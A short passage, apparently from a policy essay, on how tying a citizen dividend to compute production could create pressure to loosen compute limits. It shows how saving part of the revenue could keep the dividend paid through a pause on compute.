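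*Plan A* partly gives up this advantage, because it links each citizen's dividend to how much computing power is produced. Voters who wanted a bigger payment would have a reason to demand a looser limit. The government could weaken that link by saving some of the revenue. If revenue were steady and the government saved a third of it each year, four years of savings would pay the whole dividend through a two-year pause. If revenue doubled every year, the same policy would cover slightly less than one year.
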